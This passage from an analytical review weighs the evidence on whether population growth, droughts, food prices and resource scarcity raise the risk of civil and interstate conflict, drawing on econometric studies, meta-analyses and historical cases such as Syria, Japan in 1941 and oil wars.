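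The two studies also differ on where the effect occurs. In his 2011 paper, Brückner found that population growth clearly raised the risk of war in sub-Saharan Africa but had no significant effect in the world as a whole. Acemoglu and colleagues found a large effect in a sample with almost no sub-Saharan countries. Brückner also found weaker signs of an effect in Asia, so the results don't conflict completely, but neither study confirms the other.

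### Weaker results from other comparisons

Urdal's comparison of countries found little sign that population pressure starts conflicts, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates. It covered 7,752 annual observations, including dependent territories, and accounted for poverty, type of government, country size and the time since the last conflict. Countries with little productive land per person had slightly fewer conflicts, the opposite of what neo-Malthusians expect, though the relationship was weak. Poor countries under heavy population pressure were no more prone to conflict than other poor countries.

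Neo-Malthusians worry most about countries where land is already scarce and the population is still growing quickly. In a partial exception to Urdal's other results, this combination raised the risk of conflict in the 1970s, but the link disappeared when he excluded colonies and other dependencies. After the Cold War, countries with fast-growing cities had fewer conflicts.

Urdal's results probably differ from those of Acemoglu and colleagues partly because they measured population growth over different periods. Urdal looked at whether a country was growing quickly around the time a conflict began, while Acemoglu and colleagues looked at forty years of accumulated growth. In their data, the effect is weaker if the period ends in 1960 or 1970, perhaps because scarcity takes decades to develop. Urdal also used infant mortality to account for poverty, which would hide some of the effect of population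 growth if it makes countries poorer. He did not correct for the effect of war on population.

Even so, his results are a good reason to doubt the larger estimates. If a 10 per cent rise in population added 0.6 years of war per decade everywhere, a study this large should have found some sign of it outside the 1970s.

Urdal suspected that national averages hid local effects, and later work suggests he was partly right. In *Climate Change, Demography, Environmental Degradation, and Armed Conflict*, Raleigh and Urdal used data on where people live and where fighting takes place. They found that population growth and density were associated with more civil conflict, but political and economic conditions generally mattered more.

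Researchers at Linnaeus University in Sweden reported in 2026 that internal conflict becomes more likely as a population puts more pressure on its environment. Democracies were much less likely than autocracies to have violent conflicts, but rising pressure increased their risk too. These findings are only indirect evidence about population growth, because the pressure also depends on how much people consume and how they farm.

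### Young populations

Some researchers think a population's age structure matters more than its size. A youth bulge, an unusually large share of young people in a population, could make rebellion easier because young men without land or steady work have little to lose by joining an armed group. Urdal moved towards this view after his early study. The Wilson Center's *Demography and Conflict* (2007) reports a talk that year in which he urged countries with larger, younger and more urban populations to manage resources flexibly and strengthen local government to reduce the risk of civil conflict.

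The best evidence again uses drought. In *Youth Bulges and Civil Conflict*, Flückiger and Ludwig compared sub-Saharan age groups by the amount of drought in their birth year. Fewer babies are born or survive in a drought, so the country has fewer teenagers fifteen to nineteen years later. They found that a larger group of 15- to 19-year-olds raised the risk of low-intensity conflict.

This design avoids the main weakness of Brückner's, because a famine is unlikely to keep rebels from fighting fifteen years after it ends. But children who survive a famine may grow up less healthy and less educated, so the smaller age groups may differ from the larger ones in more than size. If poor health and schooling make people more likely to rebel, the true effect of an age group's size would be larger than the estimate.

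Acemoglu and colleagues found no significant effect of the share of people aged 15 to 34, and the effect of total population remained when they included that share in their calculations. In some of their simple correlations, countries with more young people had less conflict. But the medical advances hardly changed the share of young people, so their method was not well suited to detecting an effect of youth. Their test that combined the medical advances with the age share also counted only civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, whereas Flückiger and Ludwig found an effect on smaller conflicts.

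Youth bulges are temporary, so if they cause civil wars, the risk should fall some fifteen to thirty years after birth rates do, even if the population stays large. The risk would also have little to do with scarcity. A government could reduce it by creating jobs for young people, without doing anything about land or water.

### Potatoes and peace

If growing populations cause conflict by outgrowing the food supply, a lasting improvement in farming should reduce it. Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues (2019) tested this using the potato in *The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400–1900*. Europeans brought the potato from the Americas after 1492, and it gave farmers with suitable land far more food per hectare. They mapped battles in Europe, the Near East and North Africa over five centuries and found that potatoes led to a sizeable and permanent reduction in conflict.

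The 2017 draft of *The Long-run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400-1900* reports that the decline in conflict lasted roughly two centuries and came mainly from fewer civil conflicts. The abstract of the later version no longer mentions civil conflicts, so their role is less certain than the overall result.

Malthus would have expected the potato's benefit to wear off, since better-fed families have more surviving children. Populations did grow where people adopted the potato, yet conflict stayed lower. This fits the view that growth is dangerous only when it outpaces productivity, and counts against a simple rule that more people means more war. The potato may have reduced conflict not only by easing scarcity but also by making raiding less profitable, since soldiers can carry off grain from a barn much more easily than they can dig up a field of potatoes.

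### What another billion people would imply

The world has about 8.3 billion people, and another billion would raise the logarithm of its population by 0.11. Applying the main estimate of Acemoglu and colleagues gives

0.11 × 0.617 × 10 ≈ 0.7

more years of civil war per country per decade. Across some 195 countries, that would mean about 14 more of them at war at any given time.

The first problem with this calculation is that it uses world population, while the estimate concerns growth in individual countries and gives each of them equal weight. Suppose one country has 100 million people and does not grow, while another has 10 million and doubles. Their combined population rises by 9 per cent, which would imply 0.5 extra years of war per country. Averaging the two countries' growth instead gives 2.1 years. The same method would also predict less civil war in Japan, which has none, as its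 population shrinks.

It also assumes that productivity will grow no faster than it did in the slow-growing countries that account for nearly all of the estimated effect. On Kuruc's figures, ordinary economic growth would usually offset the extra billion's effect on average world income within a year. If it does, the extra billion should add much less than 0.7 years in most countries, and perhaps close to nothing.

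The estimate is more relevant to a country such as Niger, where the population is doubling and many people farm. The same calculation implies about 4 extra years of civil war per decade there. That figure is probably too high, because the effect has weakened since the 1980s and the simple comparison of high-disease and low-disease countries implies fewer than 3 extra years. But a substantial increase in risk is plausible if farming does not improve.

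## What droughts, water shortages and food prices show about conflict

Population grows too steadily for researchers to easily separate its effects from those of other changes. Niger has more people every year, but it also has more weapons, more roads and a bigger capital city, and any of these might affect the risk of war. Rainfall is more useful to study because it varies from year to year and neither governments nor armies control it. Researchers studying whether scarcity leads to violence therefore mostly look at droughts, heatwaves and sudden jumps in food prices.

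### What a bad year can and cannot show

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, accept only studies that compare each place with its own past, as Brückner did for population. Nigeria in a hot year is a fair match for Nigeria in a mild one, but Norway is not. Nearly all these studies estimate some version of this equation:

conflict = β × weather + µ + θ + ε

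The constant µ stands for all the lasting features of a place, such as its geography and history. The constant θ stands for whatever changed everywhere in a given year, and ε is the unexplained remainder. That leaves β as the effect of the weather. Hsiang and colleagues also reject results from models that hold income fixed, because these leave out any violence that drought causes by making people poorer.

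The same equation filters out gradual demographic change, which could otherwise distort β. So even a perfect drought study would measure the effect of a bad year at the population a country had at the time. To apply the result to population growth, we have to assume people respond to a slow shortage as they do to a sudden one.

Droughts probably don't affect conflict in the same way as gradual population growth. A drought could cut a district's harvest by 20 per cent in one season, while population growth of 2.5 per cent a year would take nine years to cut land per person by as much. In nine years, farmers can dig wells, change crops or move. A drought also lowers this year's earnings without making the land much less valuable in later years. In the model of fighting over land, it temporarily reduces the earnings people give up to fight, but barely changes the value of the land they could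 win. Population growth lowers each person's wages and share of the land together, so the effect of a drought may well exaggerate the effect of gradual crowding.

However, Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) report in *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* that estimates of climate's effect on conflict tend to be larger when they cover longer periods, and suggest that people may fail to adapt even over a decade.

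### Sixty studies and one average

Hsiang and colleagues collected 60 studies of violence, from horn-honking drivers to the collapse of empires, and reanalysed many of them. To compare the modern ones, they expressed each result as the change in violence when temperature or rainfall departs from its local average by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies. In an African country, one standard deviation of temperature is roughly an extra 0.4°C for a year.

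They then averaged the results, giving precise estimates more weight. Suppose one study finds a 20 per cent increase with a standard error of 10 points, and another finds 5 per cent with a standard error of 2.5. The second is four times as precise, so it gets sixteen times the weight, and the average is about 6 per cent instead of 12.5.

| Rise in violence per standard deviation | Between individuals | Between groups |
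|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 2.3% | 11.1% |
| Median study | 3.9% | 13.6% |
| Weighted average, temperature only | 2.3% | 13.2% |

These are percentages of the existing rate, so a country with a 10 per cent chance of conflict in a normal year would have about an 11 per cent chance in a bad one. The effect on personal violence is smaller in percentage terms but involves far more incidents. The United States had more than two million violent crimes a year between 1979 and 2009, and 2.3 per cent of two million is 46,000.

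All 27 modern estimates of the effect of temperature pointed towards more violence in hotter conditions, which would be very unlikely by chance. But heat is a poor stand-in for scarcity, because it can make people more aggressive even when nothing is scarce. Police officers in training are readier to use force in a hot room, and drivers honk more on hot days. Rainfall is more closely tied to scarcity, and its effect on violence was generally smaller.

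### The argument over the average

Twenty-six researchers, including Gleditsch, Goldstone and Urdal, objected in *One effect to rule them all?* (Buhaug, Nordkvelle et al. 2014). They pointed out that 19 of the 22 modern studies of group conflict included African countries, and that more than half of those covered only sub-Saharan Africa since 1980. Treating such studies as independent makes the average look more certain than it is. The average also mixed land invasions, riots and civil wars, which may have different causes.

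Their most serious objection was about which studies the meta-analysis included. For the link between national rainfall and civil conflict, it used a single published result, from a 2004 paper by Miguel himself and two co-authors. That paper found that a five-percentage-point fall in an African country's growth rate raised the likelihood of conflict the next year by half. The meta-analysis left out a 2011 reply by Antonio Ciccone, another of the 26 critics, who argued that the pattern came from unusually wet years two years before a conflict rather than dry years just before it, and that newer data showed no link with rainfall.

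Buhaug and colleagues reran the calculation with civil conflicts only, all the main weather measures from each study, and the weather in the period before each conflict. The typical effect fell to 3.5 per cent, and 95 per cent of the estimated effects lay in a range that included both large increases and large decreases.

In an unusually sharp reply, *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014) accused the critics of misrepresentation and coding errors. They also made the good statistical point that the range of results measures how much effects vary, not how uncertain the average is. Among 100 people aged 1 to 100, the average age is 50.5 with a margin of error from about 45 to 56, even though most of the people fall outside that range. They added that their result held even if every pair of studies was strongly correlated, and that it would disappear only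 if they had overlooked more than 80 studies like their least favourable one.

They then took the critics' own selection of studies and added up the effects in the year of the bad weather and the year after. This gave a 4.1 per cent increase in conflict for all weather measures and 11.2 per cent for temperature alone, both clearly above zero. Counting only the year of the bad weather gave 10 per cent for all measures, so some of the extra conflict may have been conflict that would otherwise have happened a year later. Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014), in *Climate and conflict*, admitted a minor coding error and some unclear explanations, but stood by their concerns.

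Hsiang and colleagues were right that an average can be well above zero while individual effects vary widely, but the variation matters more to someone asking about a particular country. When both sides used the same studies of civil conflict and counted the following year, their overall averages were 3.5 and 4.1 per cent, a difference that seems too small to justify the anger between them.

### The estimate shrinks

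Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Climate and Conflict*, extended the average to 55 studies and got much the same result as before. Their latest survey, with Ferguson, covers 80 studies and finds a median effect on group conflict of about 5 per cent, roughly half the earlier size. The IGC, a research centre that studies growth in poor countries, gives the average as about 2.5 per cent in its post *Does climate change cause conflict*.

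| Synthesis | Rise in group conflict per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Hsiang and colleagues, 2013 | 11.1% |
| Buhaug and colleagues, 2014, civil conflict only | 3.5% |
| Burke and colleagues, 2015, temperature only | 11.3% |
| Burke and colleagues, latest survey | Median about 5%, average about 2.5% |

The lower figure also fits the forecast in *Climate change and conflict*, where Burke, Hsiang and Miguel expect climate change to raise group conflict by 4.9 to 9.8 per cent by 2050 and personal violence by 3.8 to 7.6 per cent. If places warm by two to four standard deviations, as the 2013 paper expected, that works out at about 2.5 per cent per standard deviation for group conflict and 1.9 per cent for personal violence. These estimates are much closer together than those from 2013, when the effect on group conflict was nearly five times the effect on personal violence.

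These figures allow a rough guess at *b*, the elasticity of conflict with respect to resource pressure. If a year one standard deviation worse than average cuts the local food supply by 10 per cent (an invented but plausible figure), a 2.5 to 5 per cent rise in conflict makes *b* about 0.25 to 0.5. If the cut is only 5 per cent, *b* doubles. These estimates are for sudden shortages, and *b* is probably lower for gradual ones.

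A 2026 study led by Tyler Bagwell of Rice University suggests that scarcity, and not heat alone, contributes to conflict. According to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*, the team compared the locations and timing of more than 500 conflict outbreaks between 1950 and 2023 with El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to some regions and rain to others. Conflict was more likely during El Niño than during its cool counterpart, La Niña, but mainly in the regions that El Niño makes drier. The team found no credible link in regions where El Niño brings rain.

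The risk did not rise steadily with a region's exposure to El Niño, which suggests a threshold. If so, moderate scarcity might have no effect for years, then a large one once it crosses that threshold. Justin Mankin, a co-author, told Berwyn in *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* that social, economic and demographic conditions influence conflict far more than climate does, and that climate mostly "shifts when and where" existing weaknesses turn into violence.

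### Where experts rank climate

After years of arguing in public, some of the researchers tried interviews instead. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach, Kraan and colleagues interviewed 11 leading experts, including both Burke and Buhaug, for six to eight hours each and then brought them together for two days. The group considered only organised armed conflict within countries.

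All 11 agreed that climate had affected such conflicts over the past century. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk it had influenced ran from 3 to 20 per cent. Each expert then ranked 16 causes of conflict by importance, and four stood out:

- low economic and social development
- weak states
- inequality between groups
- a recent history of violence

The experts ranked climate low on the list and were less certain about its influence than about that of any other cause. They thought climate had little effect on the four leading causes and more on economic shocks and dependence on natural resources, which they considered much less important for conflict overall.

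On average, the experts judged that climate had substantially raised the risk in about 5 per cent of conflicts so far. They put the probability of a substantial increase at 13 per cent if the world warms by 2°C and 26 per cent at 4°C, assuming societies otherwise stay as they are. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10 to 50 per cent.

These are opinions, though well-informed ones. Cullen Hendrix and John O'Loughlin, both panel members, admit in New Security Beat's *In Search of Consensus on Climate-Conflict Links* that voices from the global South were "notably absent". Still, agreement among people who had accused each other of basic errors is fairly strong evidence that scarcity from bad weather matters less than poverty and weak government.

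### Herders, farmers and water

Most violence over water is between neighbours, while states that share a river seldom fight over it. The best-studied cases involve African herders who move their animals with the seasons. In a normal year, they reach farming districts after the harvest, and both sides benefit because the cattle eat the stubble and manure the fields. If the rains fail on the herders' pastures, they have to come early, and their cattle eat unharvested crops.

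Eoin McGuirk and Nathan Nunn tested this explanation with records of African conflicts from 1989 to 2018. They looked at rainfall in the herders' territory and violence in the farming areas next to it, so a failed harvest where the fighting took place could not explain the result. Low rainfall led to more conflict in the neighbouring farmland. The effect appeared in the wet season, when crops are in the ground, but not in the dry season. Burke and colleagues report that the effect was weaker where herders were better represented in national government.

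This is good evidence that a shortage of grass and water can lead to killing. Population growth could make it worse if farmers plough up old grazing routes, but McGuirk and Nunn's comparison does not measure this effect. The violence is serious but not on the scale of a major war. In *Key Areas Where Water Scarcity Intensifies Risks of Conflict* (Michel, Gedan and colleagues, 2026), Marcus King counts more than 15,000 deaths in and around the Sahel since 2010, or a little under a thousand a year. He adds that ethnic and religious divisions deepen the disputes, and that extremist groups may try to control wells.

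Evidence from Kenya is a reason not to generalise about drought and conflict. Ole Magnus Theisen studied organised violence there between 1989 and 2004 and found that dry years tended to make the following year more peaceful, while election years were more violent. Raiders need strong animals and water along the way, and both are harder to find in a drought. Mach and colleagues also note that scarcity can reduce conflict by making it harder to sustain an armed group.

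### Food prices

A drought mainly hurts the people who live through it, but a rise in grain prices can hurt people in cities on other continents. If food prices rise by 30 per cent, a family that spends 60 per cent of its income on food needs 18 per cent more income to buy what it bought before, while a farmer with grain to sell becomes richer.

McGuirk and Marshall Burke used this difference in a 2020 study. They divided Africa into small cells, identified the crops people grew and ate in each, and tracked the world prices of those crops, which local fighting rarely changes. When prices rose, farming areas had less fighting over territory, presumably because farm work paid better than soldiering. But they had more theft and looting, because the harvest had become worth stealing. Higher prices increased both kinds of conflict in areas that grew no crops.

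Studies that combine farmers and consumers can find very little effect because the effects on the two groups partly cancel out. If population growth raises food prices, it may make rebellion less attractive to farmers with a surplus while making life harder for townspeople and for farmers who have to buy food.

High food prices also don't lead directly to revolution. IGC notes that a drought in France in 1788 sharply raised grain prices a year before the French Revolution. But the French state was already too deep in debt to help its people, so even this famous example fits Goldstone's account of bankrupt governments at least as well as an account based on hunger.

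### The Syrian drought

Syria became the standard example of a war blamed on drought. It had a severe drought between 2007 and 2010, and an uprising began in March 2011. In 2015 Colin Kelley and colleagues argued that the drought had driven as many as 1.5 million people from farms to the edges of cities, where population growth and refugees from Iraq had already strained housing and jobs. They calculated that climate change had made a drought of that severity two to three times more likely. They called the drought a contributing factor, but politicians and journalists often described it as the cause.

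Syria's population had more than quadrupled since 1960, so the story would have been the best modern example of the pathway's middle links if it had held up. Jan Selby and colleagues checked it step by step in 2017 and found no reliable evidence that climate change had contributed to the drought, and far less migration than the popular figure suggested. More careful estimates from the time were that about 40,000 to 60,000 families, or perhaps 300,000 people, had moved. Drought was also not the only reason they left. In 2008 the government cut fuel subsidies, which more than tripled the price of the diesel that farmers used to pump water.

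Selby and colleagues also found no solid evidence that the migrants helped to start the war. The protests that set off the uprising broke out in Daraa, in the south-west, after security forces arrested and tortured schoolchildren over anti-government graffiti. The drought may still have mattered, but the original argument needed it to cause mass migration and the migration to cause unrest, and the evidence for both steps is weak. The second step is doubtful elsewhere too. Merschroth, Lohr and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Statistical Evidence on Climate-Related Migration, Immobility, and Conflict*, found no general effect of climate-related migration on conflict.

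### Who turns a shortage into violence

If scarcity leads to violence by cutting incomes, anything that protects incomes from the weather should weaken the link. Several studies compare places before and after they gained such protection, or places with and without it. Burke and colleagues and Burke and colleagues' latest survey describe the main ones:

| Protection | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
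| Guaranteed paid work for rural households | India | Monsoon rainfall had less effect on a Maoist rebellion |
| Cash payments to poor families | Mexico | Heat had less effect on homicide, but the full effect returned within five years |
| Irrigation | Indonesia | Poor rainfall did not trigger conflict where irrigation was good |
| Drought-resistant sweet potatoes | China, 1470–1900 | Droughts had less effect on peasant revolts |

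Irrigation and sweet potatoes affect whether population growth leads to conflict because people can adopt them gradually as the population grows. They also show why dependence on farming is dangerous mainly when the farming depends on rain. High temperatures have much less effect on armed conflict in African countries with higher incomes. A richer government can afford to feed people in a bad year and can also suppress a rebellion more easily, so we can't tell from this finding how much each contributes to peace.

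Excluding a group from power appears to make shortages more dangerous. Andrea Guariso and Thorsten Rogall found that ethnic conflict in Africa was especially likely when a politically disadvantaged group received less rain than its more powerful neighbour. In a laboratory game in Nairobi, people from politically marginalised groups were more willing to harm other players when the room was hot. A game is weak evidence about war, but the rainfall result fits Kahl's argument about governments in which few groups have influence.

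Importing grain makes a country less dependent on its own rain but more dependent on foreign harvests and foreign governments. Mach and colleagues give the example of a government that bans food exports after a crop failure, which protects its own people but may cause instability in the countries that import its food.

Researchers risk finding whatever condition they look for. Michelini (2025), in *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk*, tested 66 possible conditions, including population, infant mortality and democracy, in up to 1,344 combinations of region, period, scale and type of conflict. Only one, a place's existing risk of conflict, mattered consistently for how many people died. Each extra percentage point of that risk went with a 0.25 per cent larger effect of drought. Even that result was statistically significant in only 17.7 per cent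 of the combinations, when chance alone would produce up to 10 per cent.

Michelini gives good reason to doubt that the results of the irrigation and cash payment studies hold everywhere, but he does not refute them. Those studies are better at isolating the effect of one policy in one country. Michelini also found that drought played only a small part in armed conflict overall. On his account, poverty and exclusion make a drought more dangerous because they make war more likely whether or not there is a drought.

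### War as a cause of hunger

Hungry countries are often at war, and the war more often came before the hunger than after it. Two United Nations food agencies identified 13 places where they expected severe hunger to worsen between June and November 2026. Conflict was the main cause in 12 of them, according to *Armed Conflict, Funding Cuts and Supply Chain Pressures Deepen Global Hunger Risks* (Malawista, 2026). Sudan, Yemen, Gaza, South Sudan and Somalia all faced a risk of famine. In Nigeria, the agencies expected about 34.8 million people to face high levels of acute food insecurity.

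Armies cause hunger by burning or stealing crops, blocking roads and markets, and driving farmers off their land. In 2025, 117.3 million people were living away from home because of violence or persecution, and they need food in places that may already be short of it. War can also raise prices far from the fighting, as the invasion of Ukraine did in 2022. Meanwhile, funding for humanitarian groups fell by an estimated 59 per cent between 2022 and 2025.

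*Armed Conflict and Climate Change*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, calls the effect of climate on conflict modest and the effect of conflict on vulnerability to climate "very strong". Conflict and vulnerability can each worsen the other, since people impoverished by one war have less to lose by joining another. A simple comparison of hunger and war is therefore almost useless for measuring *b*. It would count Sudan as a case of scarcity leading to conflict, although the famine there followed the outbreak of war in 2023.

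## Whether scarcity causes wars between major powers

The civil wars in the last three sections killed many people, but none threatened humanity's survival. A war between states with large nuclear arsenals could, so the argument that population growth raises existential risk through conflict depends most on whether scarcity causes such wars. If scarcity leads only to rebellions in poor countries, population growth adds to existential risk only where those rebellions draw in major powers.

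Homer-Dixon found little evidence that scarcity causes wars between states, and Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson found no effect of population growth on such wars. The argument that scarcity causes wars between major powers is older than both findings, and its main examples are industrial empires.

### Lateral pressure

In the 1970s the political scientists Nazli Choucri and Robert North proposed that growing societies tend to push outwards. They called this lateral pressure, which Choucri, in *The Theory of Lateral Pressure Highlights of Quantification & Empirical Analysis*, defines as any tendency to extend activities, influence and control beyond established borders. The theory starts from three "master variables", which MIT's *Globalization & International Relations* lists as population, technology and natural resources. It then has four steps:

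1. A growing population needs more food, fuel and materials, and new technology adds to the demand.
2. If demand outgrows the resources at home, the country looks abroad. It may send out emigrants, but more often it trades or uses force.
3. Other countries are expanding too, and their spheres of influence overlap.
4. Rivalry where they overlap can lead to hostility, then escalation and war.

Every step depends on what governments want and can do, so expansion need not end in war. Technology matters as much as population in the theory. A country with many people and little industry needs a lot of resources but has few means of getting them from abroad, so the theory fits Germany in 1910 much better than Niger today.

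*The Theory of Lateral Pressure* describes the first large test of the theory, a statistical study of the 45 years before the First World War. A later study followed Japan for more than a century. Cranmer and Siverson (2007), in *Demography, Democracy and Disputes*, admire the theory but object that the first study covered only states already known to have fought. The study left out the United States, which did not enter the war until 1917 although its population was growing faster than Germany's. Gleditsch made the same objection to Homer-Dixon's case studies.

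### Comparing all states

Tir and Diehl's *Demographic Pressure and Interstate Conflict* (1998) avoided this problem by including every state from 1930 to 1989. They asked whether a country whose population had grown quickly over the previous ten years was more likely to be in a militarised dispute, meaning any threat, display or use of force between states. Cranmer and Siverson report that Tir and Diehl found average population growth raised the probability by about 7 per cent. If that is a proportional increase, such growth would raise a 20 per cent chance of a dispute in a given year to 21.4 per cent.

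The result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it offers little support for the pathway. Population growth made little or no difference to which state started a dispute or whether the dispute became a war. Population density had no significant effect, so Tir and Diehl conclude that states do not seem to fight for land to settle a growing population. The result also held mainly for minor powers.

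Tir and Diehl suggest that major powers get into so many disputes for other reasons that any effect of population is hard to detect. That is possible, and there have been too few great-power wars for statistics to rule out a small effect. But if population growth were a major reason for these countries' disputes, its effect should have been easier to detect.

Cranmer and Siverson extended the comparison to 1816–1994. They counted the disputes each state started, leaving out those that never went beyond threats. Most of the 1,227 that remained fell far short of war. Iran alone started 23 in 1987, all part of its attacks on shipping during the war with Iraq. No good figures exist for each country's resources over so long a period, so they used energy consumption as a substitute.

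| Type of state | Population growth alone | Population growth with falling energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic minor powers | More disputes | More disputes |
| Other minor powers | No clear effect | More disputes |
| Democratic major powers | No clear effect | No increase |
| Other major powers | No clear effect | More disputes, but not after 1920 |

The right-hand column comes closest to showing that scarcity matters. But a government that needed resources should have started disputes over territory, and Cranmer and Siverson found almost no sign of that. The extra disputes also came within two or three years and then tailed off. Cranmer and Siverson suspect that leaders started disputes abroad to distract from economic trouble at home. Some of the pattern may also be due to chance, because they estimated the effects of 11 variables at 20 time lags, which gives 220 results.

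Democratic major powers started more disputes when population and energy use were both rising. This puzzled Cranmer and Siverson, but it fits lateral pressure theory quite well. If the theory is right about these countries, their growing strength leads them to push outwards, even without a shortage at home.

### A model of war over a shrinking resource

Acemoglu and three other economists have modelled how scarcity could lead one country to invade another. Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, in *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars*, imagine a country that owns an exhaustible resource, such as oil, and a second country that imports it. Each year the importer decides how much to spend on weapons and whether to invade. Its payoff from invading is

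V(w(m) × e) − l(m)

where *e* is the stock still in the ground and *m* is the importer's level of armament. The importer captures a fraction w(m) of the stock, and the war destroys the rest. V is the value of owning what it captures, and l(m) is the cost of the weapons.

Whether scarcity makes war more tempting depends on the elasticity of demand, or how far buyers cut back when the price rises. Suppose an importer buys 100 barrels at $1 each, and then supply halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price quadruples and the bill rises from $100 to $200. With an elasticity of 2, the price rises only to about $1.41 and the bill falls to $71. The dwindling stock therefore becomes more valuable only if the elasticity is below 1. Estimates for oil are between 0.01 and 0.1 in the short run and higher but still below 1 in the long run, so the model predicts that the temptation to invade will grow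 as oil runs down.

The model leaves out population growth, but it is easy to add. If the population grew by 12 per cent while supply stayed the same, the price would rise by 25 per cent and each person's bill by 12 per cent, assuming an elasticity of 0.5.

Trade does not always prevent war in this model. In a competitive market, no oil company considers how its own sales affect the risk of invasion. A company that expects to lose its remaining oil in an invasion pumps faster. Faster pumping depletes the stock and brings the invasion closer, which gives every company a reason to pump faster still. The economists call this the "unraveling of peace". If the importer is strong enough and nothing limits the speed of pumping, war breaks out immediately.

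The exporting government can sometimes prevent this by controlling the price and the quantity sold. It slows extraction, so the importer's temptation to attack grows more slowly. But it cannot commit to generous terms in later years, so the importer has to stay armed to keep getting them. The exporter in effect pays for those weapons through the terms it offers. If that becomes too expensive, war breaks out, even though a free market might have avoided it.

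The War of the Pacific resembles the model. Chile fought Bolivia and Peru from 1879 to 1884 over guano deposits, which had become valuable as fertiliser, and Acemoglu and colleagues report that victory increased Chile's treasury by 900 per cent. A war between today's major powers would be very different because a state that attacked a nuclear power could lose its cities, whereas an attacker in the model risks only the cost of its weapons and the part of the resource that the fighting destroys. The basic model also has only one seller, no substitutes and no new discoveries, unlike the markets for copper and nickel.

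### Japan in 1941

Japan is probably the best historical example for the theory. In the 1930s it had about 70 million people on mountainous islands with almost no oil, and its population was growing by nearly a million a year. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1936 the government announced a plan to settle five million Japanese there. Japan went to war with China in 1937. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies in the summer of 1941 after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. That December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began its campaign to take the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

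An oil shortage therefore did help start a great-power war. But the shortage came from an embargo imposed in response to Japan's earlier expansion. Meierding (2020), in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, calls the invasion of the Dutch East Indies an "oil campaign", meaning an attack a country makes to supply a war it is already fighting for other reasons. She argues that without the war in China, Japan would not have fought for oil.

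The evidence for population pressure is weaker still. Only about 300,000 farm settlers went to Manchuria. After Japan lost its empire in 1945, the population of the home islands rose from about 72 million to 128 million. Japan became one of the richest countries in the world by exporting manufactured goods and importing food and fuel.

A defender of lateral pressure could fairly reply that Japan in the 1930s could not count on buying what it needed. The Depression had led other countries to raise tariffs and favour their own empires, and the United States had banned Japanese immigration in 1924. Post-war Japan had access to open markets and American protection. Trade is therefore the crucial condition, because a crowded industrial country has little reason to conquer its suppliers while they are willing to sell, but may feel trapped if they stop.

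### German "living space"

In *Mein Kampf*, Adolf Hitler claimed that Germany's growing population would outrun its farmland. He considered fewer births, better use of existing land, and more trade, but chose conquest in eastern Europe. The fear of hunger had some basis, because the British blockade during the First World War had cut Germany's food imports and contributed to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths.

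His government did not behave as though Germany had too many people. German birth rates were already below replacement when he took power in 1933, and the regime lent money to newly married couples and cancelled a quarter of the debt for each child. By the late 1930s farms and factories were short of workers, and during the war Germany forced millions of foreigners to work there. The Nazis wanted a larger German population because they wanted a larger empire. They also planned to starve or expel many of the people already living on the land, and racial ideology explains that plan much better than a shortage of wheat does.

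West Germany later took in about eight million Germans expelled from the east and still became prosperous, on much less land than the Reich had held in 1937. Oil affected the war more directly. Germany invaded the Caucasus partly to capture oilfields, but Meierding counts this as another campaign to supply a war already under way.

Germany and Japan are therefore poor evidence that population growth makes war necessary. But they do show that leaders can believe it does, or find it useful to tell their people so. That belief could be dangerous again, even without a real shortage.

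### Buying oil instead of seizing it

Meierding examined the 180 occasions between 1912 and 2010 when countries fought over territory that contained oil or gas, or that they believed did. These ranged from Turkish jets crossing into Greek airspace to the two world wars. She looked for "classic oil wars", severe conflicts that countries fought to obtain oil, and found none.

| Type of conflict | How often | Example |
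|---|---|---|
| Classic oil war | Never | None |
| "Oil gambit", an invasion to escape a threat to the regime | Once | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, 1990 |
| "Oil campaign", an attack for fuel during a wider war | A few times | Japan in the Dutch East Indies |
| "Oil spat", a minor clash over oil | About 20 times | China and Vietnam |

In most of these cases, countries were fighting mainly over something else, such as regional dominance, domestic politics or national pride. None of the disputes grew into a larger war.

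She gives four reasons why seizing oil rarely pays. The attacker has to win a war that may wreck the wells, then occupy hostile territory, then cope with sanctions or a military response from other countries. Even then, foreign companies may refuse to invest in the captured fields. Buying oil is usually much cheaper. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion to her book, she adds that countries avoided classic oil wars both when a barrel cost less than $10 and when it cost more than $145. Under the resource-war model, we would expect more of them at the higher price.

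Meierding's count depends on judgements about motive. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the invasion of Kuwait to a dispute over the Rumaila oilfield. Meierding, drawing on captured Iraqi records, thinks Saddam Hussein believed the United States was using low oil prices to destroy him. Oil mattered a good deal on either account, and she accepts that Iraq was trying to escape an economic crisis. She also points out that oil was never the only motive in these conflicts, though few wars have a single motive.

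The political scientist Jeff Colgan gives oil a larger role. He agrees that people exaggerate the threat of wars to seize oil, but he links between a quarter and a half of all wars between states since 1973 to at least one of eight oil-related mechanisms. In one, oil money keeps an aggressive leader such as Saddam Hussein in power. In another, a producer such as Iran funds armed groups abroad. Most of these mechanisms involve too much oil money rather than too little oil, so they don't support the idea that population growth leads to war by making oil scarce.

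Meierding thinks China is the country most likely to fight for oil in future, but only during a war with the United States that had begun for other reasons. If the United States cut off its oil supplies, China might attack Central Asia or Siberia. An attack on Siberia would put Russia, a third major nuclear power, at risk. Scarcity could therefore make a great-power war spread even if it did not start the war.

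### Shared rivers

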